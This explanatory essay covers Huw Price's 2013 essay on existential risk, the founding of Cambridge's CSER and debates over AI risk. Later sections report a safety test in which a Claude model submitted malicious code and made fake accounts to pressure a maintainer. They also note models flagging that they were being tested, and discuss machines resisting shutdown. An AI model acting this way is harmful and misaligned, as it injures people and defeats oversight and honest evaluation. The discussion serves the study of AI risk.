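# Huw Price's "Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen" and the Founding of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

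## The taxi ride, the three founders and the start of the centre

The New York Times published the philosopher Huw Price's essay *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen: My Route to Existential Risk* on 27 January 2013 in The Stone, the philosophy series of its Opinionator blog. Price recounts how a conversation in a Danish taxi got him interested in threats to human survival. He then argues that machines may one day match or exceed human intelligence, and that nobody has good reason to be confident about how people would fare afterwards. He also introduces readers to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, which he was still setting up with the software engineer Jaan Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees. An existential risk is, roughly, one that could cause human extinction, though the founders and other writers have defined its limits differently.

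In the summer of 2011, when the story starts, existential risk was not Price's field. He had directed the Centre for Time at the University of Sydney and written *Time's Arrow and Archimedes' Point*, according to the Berggruen Institute's biography, *Huw Price*. He was about to move to Cambridge as Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy. Price remarks in the essay that Russell himself spent the last years of his life trying to protect humanity from nuclear war.

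Tallinn, an Estonian programmer with a background in physics, had co-founded Skype in 2003 and cashed in his shares after eBay bought the company two years later. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* traces his interest in AI risk to 2007, when he came across an online essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who predicted that machines smarter than people would end human civilisation. Tallinn wrote a program to collect and order Yudkowsky's other writings, spent most of a year reading them, and then emailed him to offer help. The two talked for four hours in a Californian café, and Tallinn afterwards gave $5,000 to the institute where Yudkowsky worked. By 2011 he was travelling the world to talk about AI risk.

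Rees had been concerned with existential risk the longest of the three. He was Master of Trinity College, Cambridge, a former president of the Royal Society, and the author of *Our Final Century* (2003), a book about how humanity might not survive the next hundred years. He was also the only founder with standing in both science and government. CSER (2021), in an account of its tenth anniversary, traces his concern to his student days in the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and, in the 1980s, to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss arms control.

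### The conference and the taxi

The occasion was *Setting Time Aright*, a physics conference about time and the third international meeting of the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi), which supports research on basic questions in physics and cosmology. According to FQXi, it ran from 27 August to 1 September 2011, beginning on a chartered cruise ship from Bergen in Norway and continuing on land in Copenhagen. In *FQXi Conference 2011* (2011), a post on her blog Backreaction, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder counts about 130 scientists on board and names Tallinn among them. She explains that Tallinn, a founder of Skype, was there because the organisers had joined forces with the planners of a similar conference, and the guest list had grown to include biologists, psychologists and several people interested in artificial intelligence.

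Price was one of the organisers. FQXi's provisional *Schedule* also lists him on a panel about the universe on the afternoon of 29 August, a couple of hours after the ship docked in Copenhagen. According to Hebden (2015), whose article *Playing with Technological Dominoes* draws on interviews with Price and Rees, the taxi was going to a conference dinner. Hebden does not name the conference, but given the city, the year and the two passengers, it was very probably FQXi's.

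Price told Hebden that he realised he was sharing a ride with one of the founders of Skype and thought he had better talk to him. When he asked what Tallinn did these days, Tallinn said he devoted much of his time to warning people about the danger AI posed to humanity, which he ranked with heart disease and cancer among the things likely to kill him. Price had heard of the danger before, but by his own account Tallinn intrigued him because he had never met anyone who found it so pressing, least of all a software engineer with "their feet so firmly on the ground".

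Price already knew the idea of an intelligence explosion, also called the singularity. The statistician I. J. Good, a former colleague of Alan Turing's, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Human intelligence would soon fall far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. An intelligence explosion is not by definition a disaster. Good once tried to put an economic value on the machine and added that he was uncertain whether the value was positive or negative. Price singled out this remark in a later interview with the journalist Richard Sergay.

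Hossenfelder heard Tallinn's case at the same conference. In *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?*, posted on Backreaction on 31 August 2011, she reports a talk he gave the day before. Tallinn said he had no doubt that people would soon create an artificial intelligence. He feared that it would wipe humans out once it was superior to them, and he wished more people would think about the problem. Hossenfelder was not persuaded. She expected AI to take much longer, because the hard part would be building something that runs as stably as a human body for long enough to learn how the world works. She doubted that a really intelligent species would destroy life without a reason. She also wondered why she should mind human extinction if something more intelligent took over and nobody suffered in the transition. In the comments she conceded that Tallinn was "raising a good point", though it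 did not worry her much.

Her post is useful because it was written that week, whereas Price's account of the taxi ride comes from an essay written a year and a half later and from still later interviews. The post confirms what Tallinn was telling people in Copenhagen. Neither Price nor Hebden gives the day of the ride. Price asked Tallinn what he worked on, which he would hardly have needed to do after hearing the talk on 30 August. This suggests the ride took place the evening before, but Price may have missed the talk.

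### From a private meeting to a public announcement

Hebden reports that Price and Tallinn met again privately soon afterwards. Price was moving to Cambridge, where he already knew Rees, and it occurred to him that he might be useful "as a kind of catalyst between these two activists, and their respective circles". The role suited a newcomer with no research of his own on the subject to promote. He knew both Tallinn, who had money and a sense of urgency, and Rees, who had great scientific authority, and the two apparently did not know each other. In Cambridge, Price talked to Rees, and they arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture there so that all three could meet. At that meeting they agreed to establish the centre.

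Hebden gives no date or title for the lecture. It was very probably the one Tallinn gave on 1 February 2012 at Corpus Christi College for the university's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), which fits the place, the subject and the order of events. CSaP's *The intelligence stairway* outlines the talk. Tallinn described the history of life on Earth as a series of steps, at each of which a process produces agents better than itself at shaping the future. Self-copying molecules started evolution, evolution produced humans, and human technology largely replaced evolution as the force shaping the future. Tallinn asked whether computers smarter than their makers would be another step. Loveless's report of the evening, *The Intelligence Stairway* (2012), adds that Tallinn thought general machine intelligence was most likely to arise by accident, from a bug in a program, and estimated that about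 300 people in the world might be able to create it. He wanted policy to guard against such accidents.

The hall was full, but in Memex's *Are we really “evolution’s biggest mistake”?*, the technology writer John Naughton describes the audience, himself included, as "intrigued but unconvinced". One man was sceptical, almost derisive, and thought that Tallinn made far too much of chess computers and of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. A colleague of Naughton's objected that ordinary insecure software could already cause a catastrophe by accident, and that talk of general AI distracted from fixing it. But Naughton also wondered whether people, who readily worry about runaway biotechnology or nanotechnology, dismissed the danger from AI only because they could not conceive of machines smarter than themselves.

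At the anniversary panel in 2021, Tallinn said that in 2011 the field had lacked money, talented researchers and a reputation. A Cambridge institute could plainly help with the reputation. Tallinn also recalled that the founders had different visions for the centre: close links with the British government, raising the topic's impact in the world, and "hardcore" academic research. CSER's summary of the panel does not match visions to founders, though the first sounds a good deal like Rees, who had pressed Cambridge for years to engage with large policy questions.

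The centre's website went up in June 2012 and, under Rees's influence, its list of topics quickly grew to include synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering. In August Price and Tallinn published a popular article, *AI — Can we keep it in the box?* (2012), which opens with some commentators' advice to handle AI like a suspicious package. It quotes the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who, when asked whether computers would ever be as smart as people, replied, "Yes, but only briefly". Price and Tallinn wanted readers to ask what could be done in advance, since the future of AI, unlike the contents of a parcel, is still partly up to the people who will have to live with it.

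On 25 November the University of Cambridge announced the plan under the headline *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, which borrows Good's phrase. The announcement wrongly places Good's paper in *New Scientist*. It appeared in the volume series *Advances in Computers*, as History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* notes. The announcement described the centre as still a proposal, saying that the three men had come together "to propose a new centre" and were "aiming to establish" it, while advisers from science, policy, law and computing were signing up. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, later the centre's executive director, joined that month to help the organisation grow.

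Tallinn funded the start of the centre. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* credits a donation from him, and Popular Science puts his initial outlay in 2012 at close to $200,000. This was a modest sum for a research centre, and the university did not cover the shortfall. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Hebden that, contrary to what people imagine, a university does not simply give money to a centre with famous founders.

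This is why the sources disagree about when the centre began. CSER celebrated its tenth anniversary in December 2021, counting from the taxi ride. Popular Science and the notes to Riley's podcast interview *Huw Price* both give 2012, and Price himself has dated the centre's existence, at least online, from the launch of its website that June. The author note at the end of his January 2013 essay calls him a co-founder of "the project to establish" the centre, and as late as April 2015 Hebden wrote that it did not yet exist as a physical place. If a single date is needed, 2012 is the most sensible, since by the end of that year the centre had a name, a website, a donor and an employee, though it still had no research programme when the essay appeared.

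### What the founders meant by existential risk

Price, speaking for all three founders, defines existential risks in the essay as catastrophic risks to the human species that are "our fault" because they arise from human technologies. He acknowledges that asteroids and extreme volcanic eruptions could wipe people out too. The centre would concentrate on technology because the natural risks are better studied and arguably smaller, and most of the uncertainty is about technology.

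The claim that natural risks are minor has decent support. Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed out to Sergay that some 70,000 years have passed since a volcanic eruption came close to destroying humanity, which is, very crudely, a rate of one near miss in 700 centuries. There is no comparable rate for engineered organisms or advanced AI. Price said in his own interview that any estimate for this century depends on guessing how powerful the technology will become. He suggested a range of zero to ten per cent and added that he was no expert. A range that wide mostly reflects ignorance, but it is still a reason to study technology more closely than asteroids.

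That argument is about where to direct research, but Price makes it part of the definition of existential risk. Read strictly, his definition implies that an asteroid on course to kill everyone would not be an existential risk. A decade earlier, in *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had counted any risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. His definition covers any cause and does not require extinction. A disaster that civilisation survived but could never recover from would qualify, but a world war with conventional weapons would not, however horrible, because humanity could eventually rebuild.

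The two definitions also differ in whose survival matters. Price writes about "our species", while Bostrom writes about intelligent life that began on Earth. If machines replaced humanity and flourished, an outcome Hossenfelder could not see a reason to mind, Price would consider it a catastrophe of the kind the centre was meant to study. It is less clear whether it would be one on Bostrom's wording, since the machines might themselves count as intelligent life with its potential intact.

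CSER's usage later moved closer to Bostrom's. Ó hÉigeartaigh gave Sergay a definition with the same two halves, extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of potential, except that it concerned humanity. By then Price, too, counted asteroids and volcanoes as existential risks and had added the loss of high-tech civilisation to the loss of the species. He also thought it unwise to separate existential risks strictly from other disasters. A new pandemic might kill millions without threatening humanity as a whole, but the people who study one kind of disaster are often best placed to study the other, and a young research community had no reason to divide them.

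The people Price met through the project agreed that these dangers were important and neglected, but disagreed about which was worst. One Cambridge zoologist feared designer bacteria, released "by error or by terror" in Rees's phrase, and found the risk from AI comparatively far-fetched. Price still devoted most of the essay to AI because it was the risk that had drawn him into this work.

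## The argument that intelligence may escape the limits of biology

Price had not yet seen a strong case for being as pessimistic about AI as Tallinn had been in the taxi. But he thought that people were nearing the point at which intelligence escapes the constraints of biology, and he saw "no compelling grounds for confidence" that they would come through in reasonable shape. He concluded that the lack of such grounds was cause for concern. His conclusion does not specify how likely disaster is, so a reader could accept it and still expect things to go well.

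He rests it on three propositions:

1. The level and general shape of human intelligence are highly contingent. Biological constraints and accidents made them what they are.
2. This intelligence is nonetheless essential to people. It more or less makes them who they are, and it accounts for their success.
3. Technology is likely to offer ways round the biological constraints, either by altering human minds or by producing machines with comparable abilities.

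Price points out that the human brain evolved under different constraints from those engineers face. It has to fit through a birth canal, survive in a body that moves about in dangerous places, and run on about 1,000 calories a day, by his figure. Mutation and selection had to produce it within tens of millions of years, starting from animals that already existed.

Price pictures human intelligence as Mount Fuji, a volcano on which everyone has lived for hundreds of generations. Its height stands for how intelligent people are, and its shape for their particular way of being intelligent. A different history would have produced a different mountain. This one towers over the surrounding country, which is why its inhabitants dominate their environment, and they have lived there so long that they can hardly imagine themselves as creatures of any other. Technology now raises the prospect of "artificial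 vulcanism", which would reshape the mountain or create others, perhaps higher and in shapes nobody can yet picture. Price distrusts past experience as a guide to this change because people learned to cope with new technology while human intelligence itself stayed the same. He is also unsure whether "we" would then be humans living under machines, humans with extended minds, or descendants who were no longer human.

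Few people would deny that biology constrained the brain, but it is harder to say how much greater intelligence could be. Human intelligence could be close to the upper limit by accident, and Price admits that biology may have hit a fundamental maximum. The philosopher David Chalmers considered the same possibility in *The Singularity* (2010), the fullest philosophical treatment of the subject before Price's essay. He thought it would be surprising if evolution had happened to come close to an upper limit so recently. He also doubted that human minds are stuck on a local peak, because designers need not improve step by step as evolution does and can jump to a promising design that is quite different. This is only an argument from plausibility, but a good one, because biological constraints such as the width of the birth canal have nothing to do with the limits of thought, and it would be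 a strange coincidence if they had stopped the brain close to those limits.

### Brains or culture?

Price attributes human success to human intelligence, and adds in a parenthesis that cultural inheritance may play a role too. Many students of human evolution would give culture more weight. Cultural evolutionists argue, as in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (2020), that rather weak individual intelligence, applied by a whole population over many generations, produces tools and practices far more sophisticated than any single genius could invent. Even the paper clip and the dinner fork went through a series of inferior versions. Bitter manioc, a food plant that contains cyanide, is a more striking example. Long leaching and toasting make it edible, but nobody can taste the small residues that do serious harm over the years, so a clever cook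 who trusted her own judgement might well decide that much of the procedure was unnecessary.

Culture matters even more because Price measures intelligence by control of the environment. Humans modify their surroundings more than any other species, and according to *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* (2024), this is largely the result of accumulated cultural adaptations. Price himself claims that the mountain has barely changed for many thousands of years, yet in that time people went from foraging to heavy industry. If their brains stayed much the same, better brains cannot explain the difference.

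One could reply that only creatures with unusual brains could have built up such a culture. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* (2023) supports this reply, describing how growing brains and cognitive abilities enabled culture to develop. But the influence may also have run the other way. In *The origins of human cumulative culture*, Migliano and Vinicius (2022) propose that teaching and accurate copying evolved in the social setting created by hunter-gatherers, who cooperated with unrelated people and moved often between camps. If so, individual intelligence seems necessary for human success but far from sufficient.

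This objection weakens the second proposition more than it weakens Price's conclusion. A machine as intelligent as one person, but cut off from what everyone else knows, would be about as formidable as one isolated person. But machines need not start from nothing. As a commenter on Hossenfelder's post at Backreaction pointed out, a machine that could absorb Wikipedia in a few seconds would not take long to learn how the world works. The objection is stronger against expectations of rapid progress. If people discovered much of what they know by trying things and waiting for the results, even a brilliant machine would often have to wait too.

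### Can machines get there?

Price calls the third proposition the most contested. Some critics complain that nobody knows what intelligence is, so the claim that machines will have it is unclear. Price gives what he calls a pragmatist's answer, which is to ask what intelligence does. Humans are much better than other species at controlling their environment, so the question becomes whether machines might be better still. This answers the complaint, because one can worry about what machines might do without defining intelligence, but it moves some of the vagueness to the word "control". Price thinks an objection on that point would be weak because machines already drive cars. But passengers still choose where those cars go, and the worrying kind of control includes making that choice.

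Chalmers had already shown how to make the argument without the word "intelligence", as a reader pointed out in *NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI*, a LessWrong discussion of Price's essay. Chalmers replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G amplifies itself, in that a system with more G can build systems with proportionately more again. Programming ability might be an example. H is something people care about, such as a kind of reasoning, and a large enough rise in G always brings some rise in H. If humans can build systems with more G than they have themselves, both G and H will explode unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it.

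If every generation of systems has at least δ times the G of the one before, the nth generation has at least δⁿ times the human level. With gains of 10 per cent per generation (δ = 1.1), G passes a hundred times the human level in the 49th generation. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, G levels off about 21 per cent above the human level. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, though he considered it more likely that people or machines would choose not to continue.

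Price's argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion, because machines could overtake people at controlling the environment without ever improving themselves. But he describes no process by which they would do so. Chalmers at least identifies what has to be true, including that skill at programming correlates with other abilities. That correlation may not hold, since a machine could be superb at programming and no good at waging war or making peace.

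Other critics are reassured by some fundamental difference between minds and computers. Price grants that computers may never write philosophy or appreciate the sublime, but he doubts that they would need to in order to control the Earth more effectively than people do. His example is the "dumb optimizer", a machine with a simple goal, such as producing IKEA furniture, that works out that it could make vastly more by taking over resources people need to survive. Being unable to do philosophy would not make such a machine safer, so a difference between minds and machines does not automatically protect people. But this does not show that the abilities computers lack are useless for control. Outmanoeuvring people who want their resources back probably requires a good understanding of people, and a critic could say that computers will lack exactly that.

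Price answers critics who point to AI's poor record with two arguments, which he calls the blow to the head and the blow from below. The first is that the brain already produces intelligence. It consists of matter that scientists can inspect, and whoever understood it would know, at least in principle, how to do the same artificially. Chalmers sets out a stricter version, the emulation argument: the brain is a machine, people will have the capacity to emulate it, and an emulation that reproduced its patterns of behaviour would count as AI. He adds that the brain need not be an ordinary computer for this to work. If it relies on exotic quantum processes, as the physicist Roger Penrose believes, engineers could build something that relies on them too. The argument is about as strong as the belief that the brain works by physical processes, which is very strong, but it establishes only that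 AI is possible. Price concedes that working out how biology produced intelligence might be beyond people for the foreseeable future.

In the blow from below, Price asks sceptics how far up the mountain they think AI could climb, perhaps to the level of a fish or an early mammal. Wherever they stop, they must say what biology did next that no machine could do, and Price has no idea what the answer could be. This argument works well against anyone who thinks machines cannot reach the summit even in principle. A more modest sceptic can decline to name a step, because she may think that every step is possible but some are extremely difficult, or that nobody yet knows where the difficulty lies.

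*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines the argument that engineers should be able to create intelligence fairly soon because blind selection produced it. Our existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily, since any creature able to ask the question will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet, even if it failed on nearly all the others. Animals that evolved intelligence separately are better evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses, like crows and elephants, developed memory and tool use. The steps from simple nervous systems to fairly complex brains thus probably did not require extraordinary luck, though octopus brains may work in a way that does not scale up.

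The timing of evolution also supports Price. Using a simple model in which evolution must pass a series of very improbable steps, Shulman and Bostrom inferred with high confidence that at most one such step has occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged. This leaves little room for a long series of improbable steps shortly before human intelligence. But copying evolution by brute force was far beyond the computers of the day. The pair estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, when the fastest computer managed 10¹⁶. Engineers would need shortcuts, and in 2012 nobody knew how many existed.

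The poor record of AI is no longer much of an argument for scepticism. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. On 2 December Anthropic published its model Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators, which the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* Sceptics can no longer argue that machines are incapable of original mathematics. Price, however, asked about control of the environment, and proving a theorem does not give a machine such control. Software agents come closer. During a test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake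 accounts to pressure its maintainer, according to the UK AI Security Institute's October report *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The institute says that no harm resulted.

Robots lag well behind. About five million of them work in factories, according to *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (Euronews, 2026), but engineers can arrange factories to suit them. Shipments of humanoid robots have quadrupled this year, but *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reported in October that most were still in laboratories and showrooms. The best recent test of control in untidy surroundings comes from the company Figure, which had its humanoids tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed the whole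 task in 56 per cent of trials, against 9 per cent for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour. That is rapid progress, but most people can do these chores more reliably. Price's third proposition is much better supported than it was in 2013, but machines that control the physical world better than humanity does are still a prediction.

### Why would capable machines do harm?

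Even if the prediction comes true, the three propositions give no reason to think that anyone would suffer. Machines more intelligent than people need not be bad for them, and Price mentions that cockroaches and rats have done rather well out of human success. His argument needs a further premise about what more capable machines would do to people. In its place he offers only the dumb optimizer, an idea he attributes to "people who worry about these things" and does not defend.

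Hossenfelder had argued the opposite in Copenhagen in 2011. She held that it takes little intelligence to understand that life is precious, because life takes time and resources to create. In her view, people destroy life through negligence or stupidity, yet even they try to save other species from extinction. She therefore advised anyone who wanted to survive an AI to make it really intelligent. A commenter named Mitchell replied with the "paperclip maximizer", an example similar to Price's furniture factory, in which a paperclip factory's software acquires superhuman abilities, keeps its old goal and takes the Earth apart for material. Hossenfelder answered that such a machine would know that diversity benefits the environment it depends on. Another commenter, Alexander, asked why diversity should be useful to a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. She replied that diverse systems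 are more resilient and better at exploiting resources.

Alexander's question exposes the weak point. Hossenfelder's answer shows that a clever machine would protect living things for as long as they helped it make paperclips, but people who call life precious usually mean it is worth keeping even when it is useless.

The year after this exchange, Bostrom (2012) gave the commenters' side its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argues that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its ultimate goal can be, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. He allows some exceptions, such as an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire supports the thesis,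 but the thesis does not depend on it. Even if some moral truths would move any fully rational being, a machine could be a superb planner and lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what one means by intelligence. Hossenfelder has something like wisdom in mind, and a wise machine would presumably be kind to us. Price's pragmatist test concerns only control, so a machine could pass it without being wise. Chalmers raised the possibility that Immanuel Kant was right and that reason favours some values over others, in which case an explosion of intelligence might bring an explosion of morality. He leaned towards Hume's opposing view, but was not certain.

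In March 2008, the physicist and AI researcher Steve Omohundro tried to show how indifference could lead to harm, using the example of a chess robot. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of his talk, argues that a sufficiently powerful robot whose only goal was to play chess would resist being switched off, because it could then play no more games. It would also try to copy itself and to gather space, energy and matter, which help with almost any goal, and nothing in its goal would stop it from hurting people along the way. Bostrom makes the same point with a goal that sounds harmless, making 32 paperclips. After making them, the machine could keep using resources to check and recheck the count, as long as it could do so without sacrificing anything it valued.

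*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves it searches. That is true of ordinary chess programs, which cannot represent the possibility of being unplugged. But Omohundro's and Price's arguments apply only to systems that can model the wider world and act in it. A furniture factory that works out how to seize a planet's resources is such a system, however dumb its goal.

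Bostrom's thesis is also limited to which combinations of goals and intelligence are possible, and he leaves open which ones people will build. Designers do not pick goals at random, and an agent that faces equally powerful rivals, or lacks easy ways to get resources, may not benefit from expanding. But the idea that a machine might understand harm and cause it anyway is no longer purely theoretical. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed its July test, Claude Mythos 5 attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real and unrelated person, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would last outside a test.

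## The argument that uncertainty is a reason for study

Price argues that people should now study what would follow if machines surpassed human intelligence, because this may happen within a period people could reasonably care about and nobody has good grounds for confidence about the outcome. His argument also relies on the claim that study might "shift some probability from the bad side to the good".

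The claims about timing and survival both concern missing evidence. Price sees no good reason to believe that intelligence will never escape from the head, but that is different from having evidence that it soon will. No one can decide what to do from such gaps in knowledge alone. The practical conclusion depends on the claim that study would help, and Price gives that claim the least support. In *Calling Attention to Elephants*, a later essay on neglected ideas, Price (2024) is much more confident that AI risk needs study than he is about what the study will find.

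Price also assumes that study is cheap, which it was. About seven billion people were alive in 2012. If the nearly $200,000 Tallinn initially spent lowered the chance of everyone's death by one in a billion, it saved seven lives on average, at less than $29,000 each. Rich governments routinely spend far more than that to prevent a death. But nobody can measure an effect that small, and the spending might even have increased the risk, since research that draws attention to powerful AI could encourage people to build it. He does not consider this possibility in the essay.

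### What Tallinn's estimate means

In the taxi, Tallinn said he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. In the United States in 2011, each of these diseases caused a little under a quarter of all deaths. Tallinn's remark implies a risk of about 23 per cent, or 47 per cent if he meant the two together. Spread evenly over the roughly 40 years that a man of 39 might expect to live, 23 per cent comes to about 0.65 per cent a year. This is the risk of Tallinn's own death, and an AI accident could kill him but spare most other people. But he feared that AI would wipe out humanity, so he probably thought extinction was almost as likely.

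Price rejects the figure, adding that Tallinn is not always so pessimistic, but he keeps the conclusion. He can do so because the argument for study does not depend on any particular number. If the risk is 1 per cent instead of 23, the expected number of deaths among seven billion people is still 70 million. The exact figure would matter a great deal in deciding how much to spend or whether to stop building AI, but much less in deciding whether to study the risk at all.

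### Grandchildren and seat belts

Price twice asks sceptics whether they would bet their grandchildren on being right, once about the dumb optimizer and once about the hope that the brain will prove too hard to understand or improve on. This raises the standard for sceptics, who must be sure enough to stake something precious on their view rather than just think disaster unlikely.

This is a fair objection to treating "unlikely" as "safe to ignore". But parents reasonably accept a small risk to their children's lives whenever they drive them to school, because keeping them at home forever would be worse. Whether a bet is reasonable depends on the odds and on what one gives up by refusing it, and Price mentions neither.

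The seat belt analogy, which Price takes from Tallinn, does at least address whether the precaution is worth the effort. Wearing a belt is so little trouble that it makes sense even if an accident is unlikely, and even though belts occasionally make things worse. Research likewise costs little compared with what it might protect. But engineers have tested seat belts and counted the lives they save, whereas in 2013 nobody had a comparable safeguard for AI. Founding a research centre was more like paying someone to find out whether a seat belt could be made when no car had ever crashed.

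A passenger can also buckle up without anyone else's agreement, but Price knows that humanity can't. He compares it to a fast vehicle with all the children in the back, guided by "a very large and poorly organized committee". Economists explain the committee's problem more precisely. In a lecture the Australian Treasury (2026) published in May, a minister argued that markets and governments are likely to underinvest in reducing extinction risk because such protection is a global public good and many of the people it benefits are not yet born. A country that pays for safety protects every other country too, so each is tempted to let the others pay. This is a good reason for governments or charities to fund the research, provided the research works.

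### "Big bang, low bar"

A decade after the essay, Price turned its main idea into a rule. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, October 2023), he argued that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He wanted a slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation", so that nobody would have an excuse for forgetting the principle.

The rule rests on the idea that some errors are worse than others. Price borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency departments test many healthy people with chest pain, because sending home one patient with a heart attack is much worse than running an unnecessary test. Criminal courts accept the opposite kind of error, acquitting some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones. With extinction, a false negative, which means dismissing a real danger, would be as bad as any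 error could be. Price concludes that people who want to set the danger aside should carry a much heavier burden of proof.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the elastic seals in the booster rockets, had warned six months earlier that the seals could fail. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours against flying. One NASA official asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of 1 catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed estimated about 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two of its 135 shuttle missions, which is close to the engineers' estimate.

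The *Challenger* disaster is a better example of why managers should listen to engineers than of why people should worry about AI. Price points out that Thiokol's engineers had designed the part whose failure they predicted, and that nobody was about to launch human-level AI the next day. The engineers could also name the fault and suggest the simple remedy of waiting for warmer weather, while AI researchers in 2023 had no comparable remedy.

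Price takes his acceptable level of risk from commercial aviation. He assumes about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, which is one accident in about 12 million flights, and he rounds this to 1 in 10 million. For eight billion people, a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction means 800 expected deaths, or about 660 without the rounding.

Price calls this a very crude upper bound, and by his own rule it is much too lax. If a bad crash kills 200 people, a 1 in 10 million risk amounts to 0.00002 expected deaths per flight. To keep expected deaths that low when eight billion lives are at risk, the chance of extinction would have to be about 1 in 400 trillion, and nobody could show that anything is that safe. It is also unclear what counts as a flight for AI. If it is a year of living with advanced AI, a 1 in 10 million risk comes to about 80,000 expected deaths over a century.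 If it is the release of a new model, the total depends on how many models companies release.

Any threshold may still be better than none. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) warns that if scientists defend an experiment by calling the risk of catastrophe fairly low, without comparing it to a threshold set beforehand, they may seem to be supporting a conclusion they had already reached.

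### The dispute with *Nature*

Price was answering a June 2023 *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors objected that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine fuels competition between nations, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. They also thought it let a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. They dismissed talk of existential risk as "fearmongering narratives".

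Price first replied with the historian Matthew Connelly, then CSER's director. In their July preprint, *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) pointed out that some of the field's leading scientists shared the concern, and argued that the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss it, least of all with the certainty that so grave a risk demands. On 3 October, *Nature* published their letter, *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well*. In his own paper that month, Price was harsher and called dismissiveness in such a case "little short of reckless".

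Price is right that the editors had not shown the risk to be negligible. But they had also claimed that talk of doomsday does damage, and Price treats this mainly as an attack on scientists' motives. The claim needs a proper answer, because a low bar for investigating a risk makes sense only when false alarms do little harm. An emergency department, for example, would test far fewer people if the test sometimes caused heart attacks.

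Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give a better answer in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. This seems right about the recent boom but less convincing about the longer history. People worried about the dangers of AI founded both OpenAI and Anthropic, which have done as much as any company to advance the technology.

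Even harmless talk about a danger uses up attention. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) accept that hostile superintelligence is possible and perhaps imminent, but deny that this settles how much anyone should worry about it, since a group of friends could spend an hour thinking up horrible ways for humanity to die out and most would not deserve much worry. Following the psychologist Elke Weber, they hold that people have a finite pool of worry, so more concern about one danger leaves less for others. They say films have made killer AI "charismatic", just as the Siberian tiger attracts more sympathy than the endangered sandy blind mole-rat, and they fear that climate change gets less attention as a result.

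Their argument has a large gap, because showing that people worry too much about AI requires knowing roughly how much worry it deserves, and Agar and Vilaça expressly offer no estimate of that. There is also some evidence against a strict trade-off. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative. Participants who saw dramatic warnings about AI remained highly concerned about its present problems. Hoes concludes in the University of Zurich's account that discussing long-term risks does not automatically take attention away from present ones. But the experiments measured public opinion, and research budgets and ministers' time are harder to expand.

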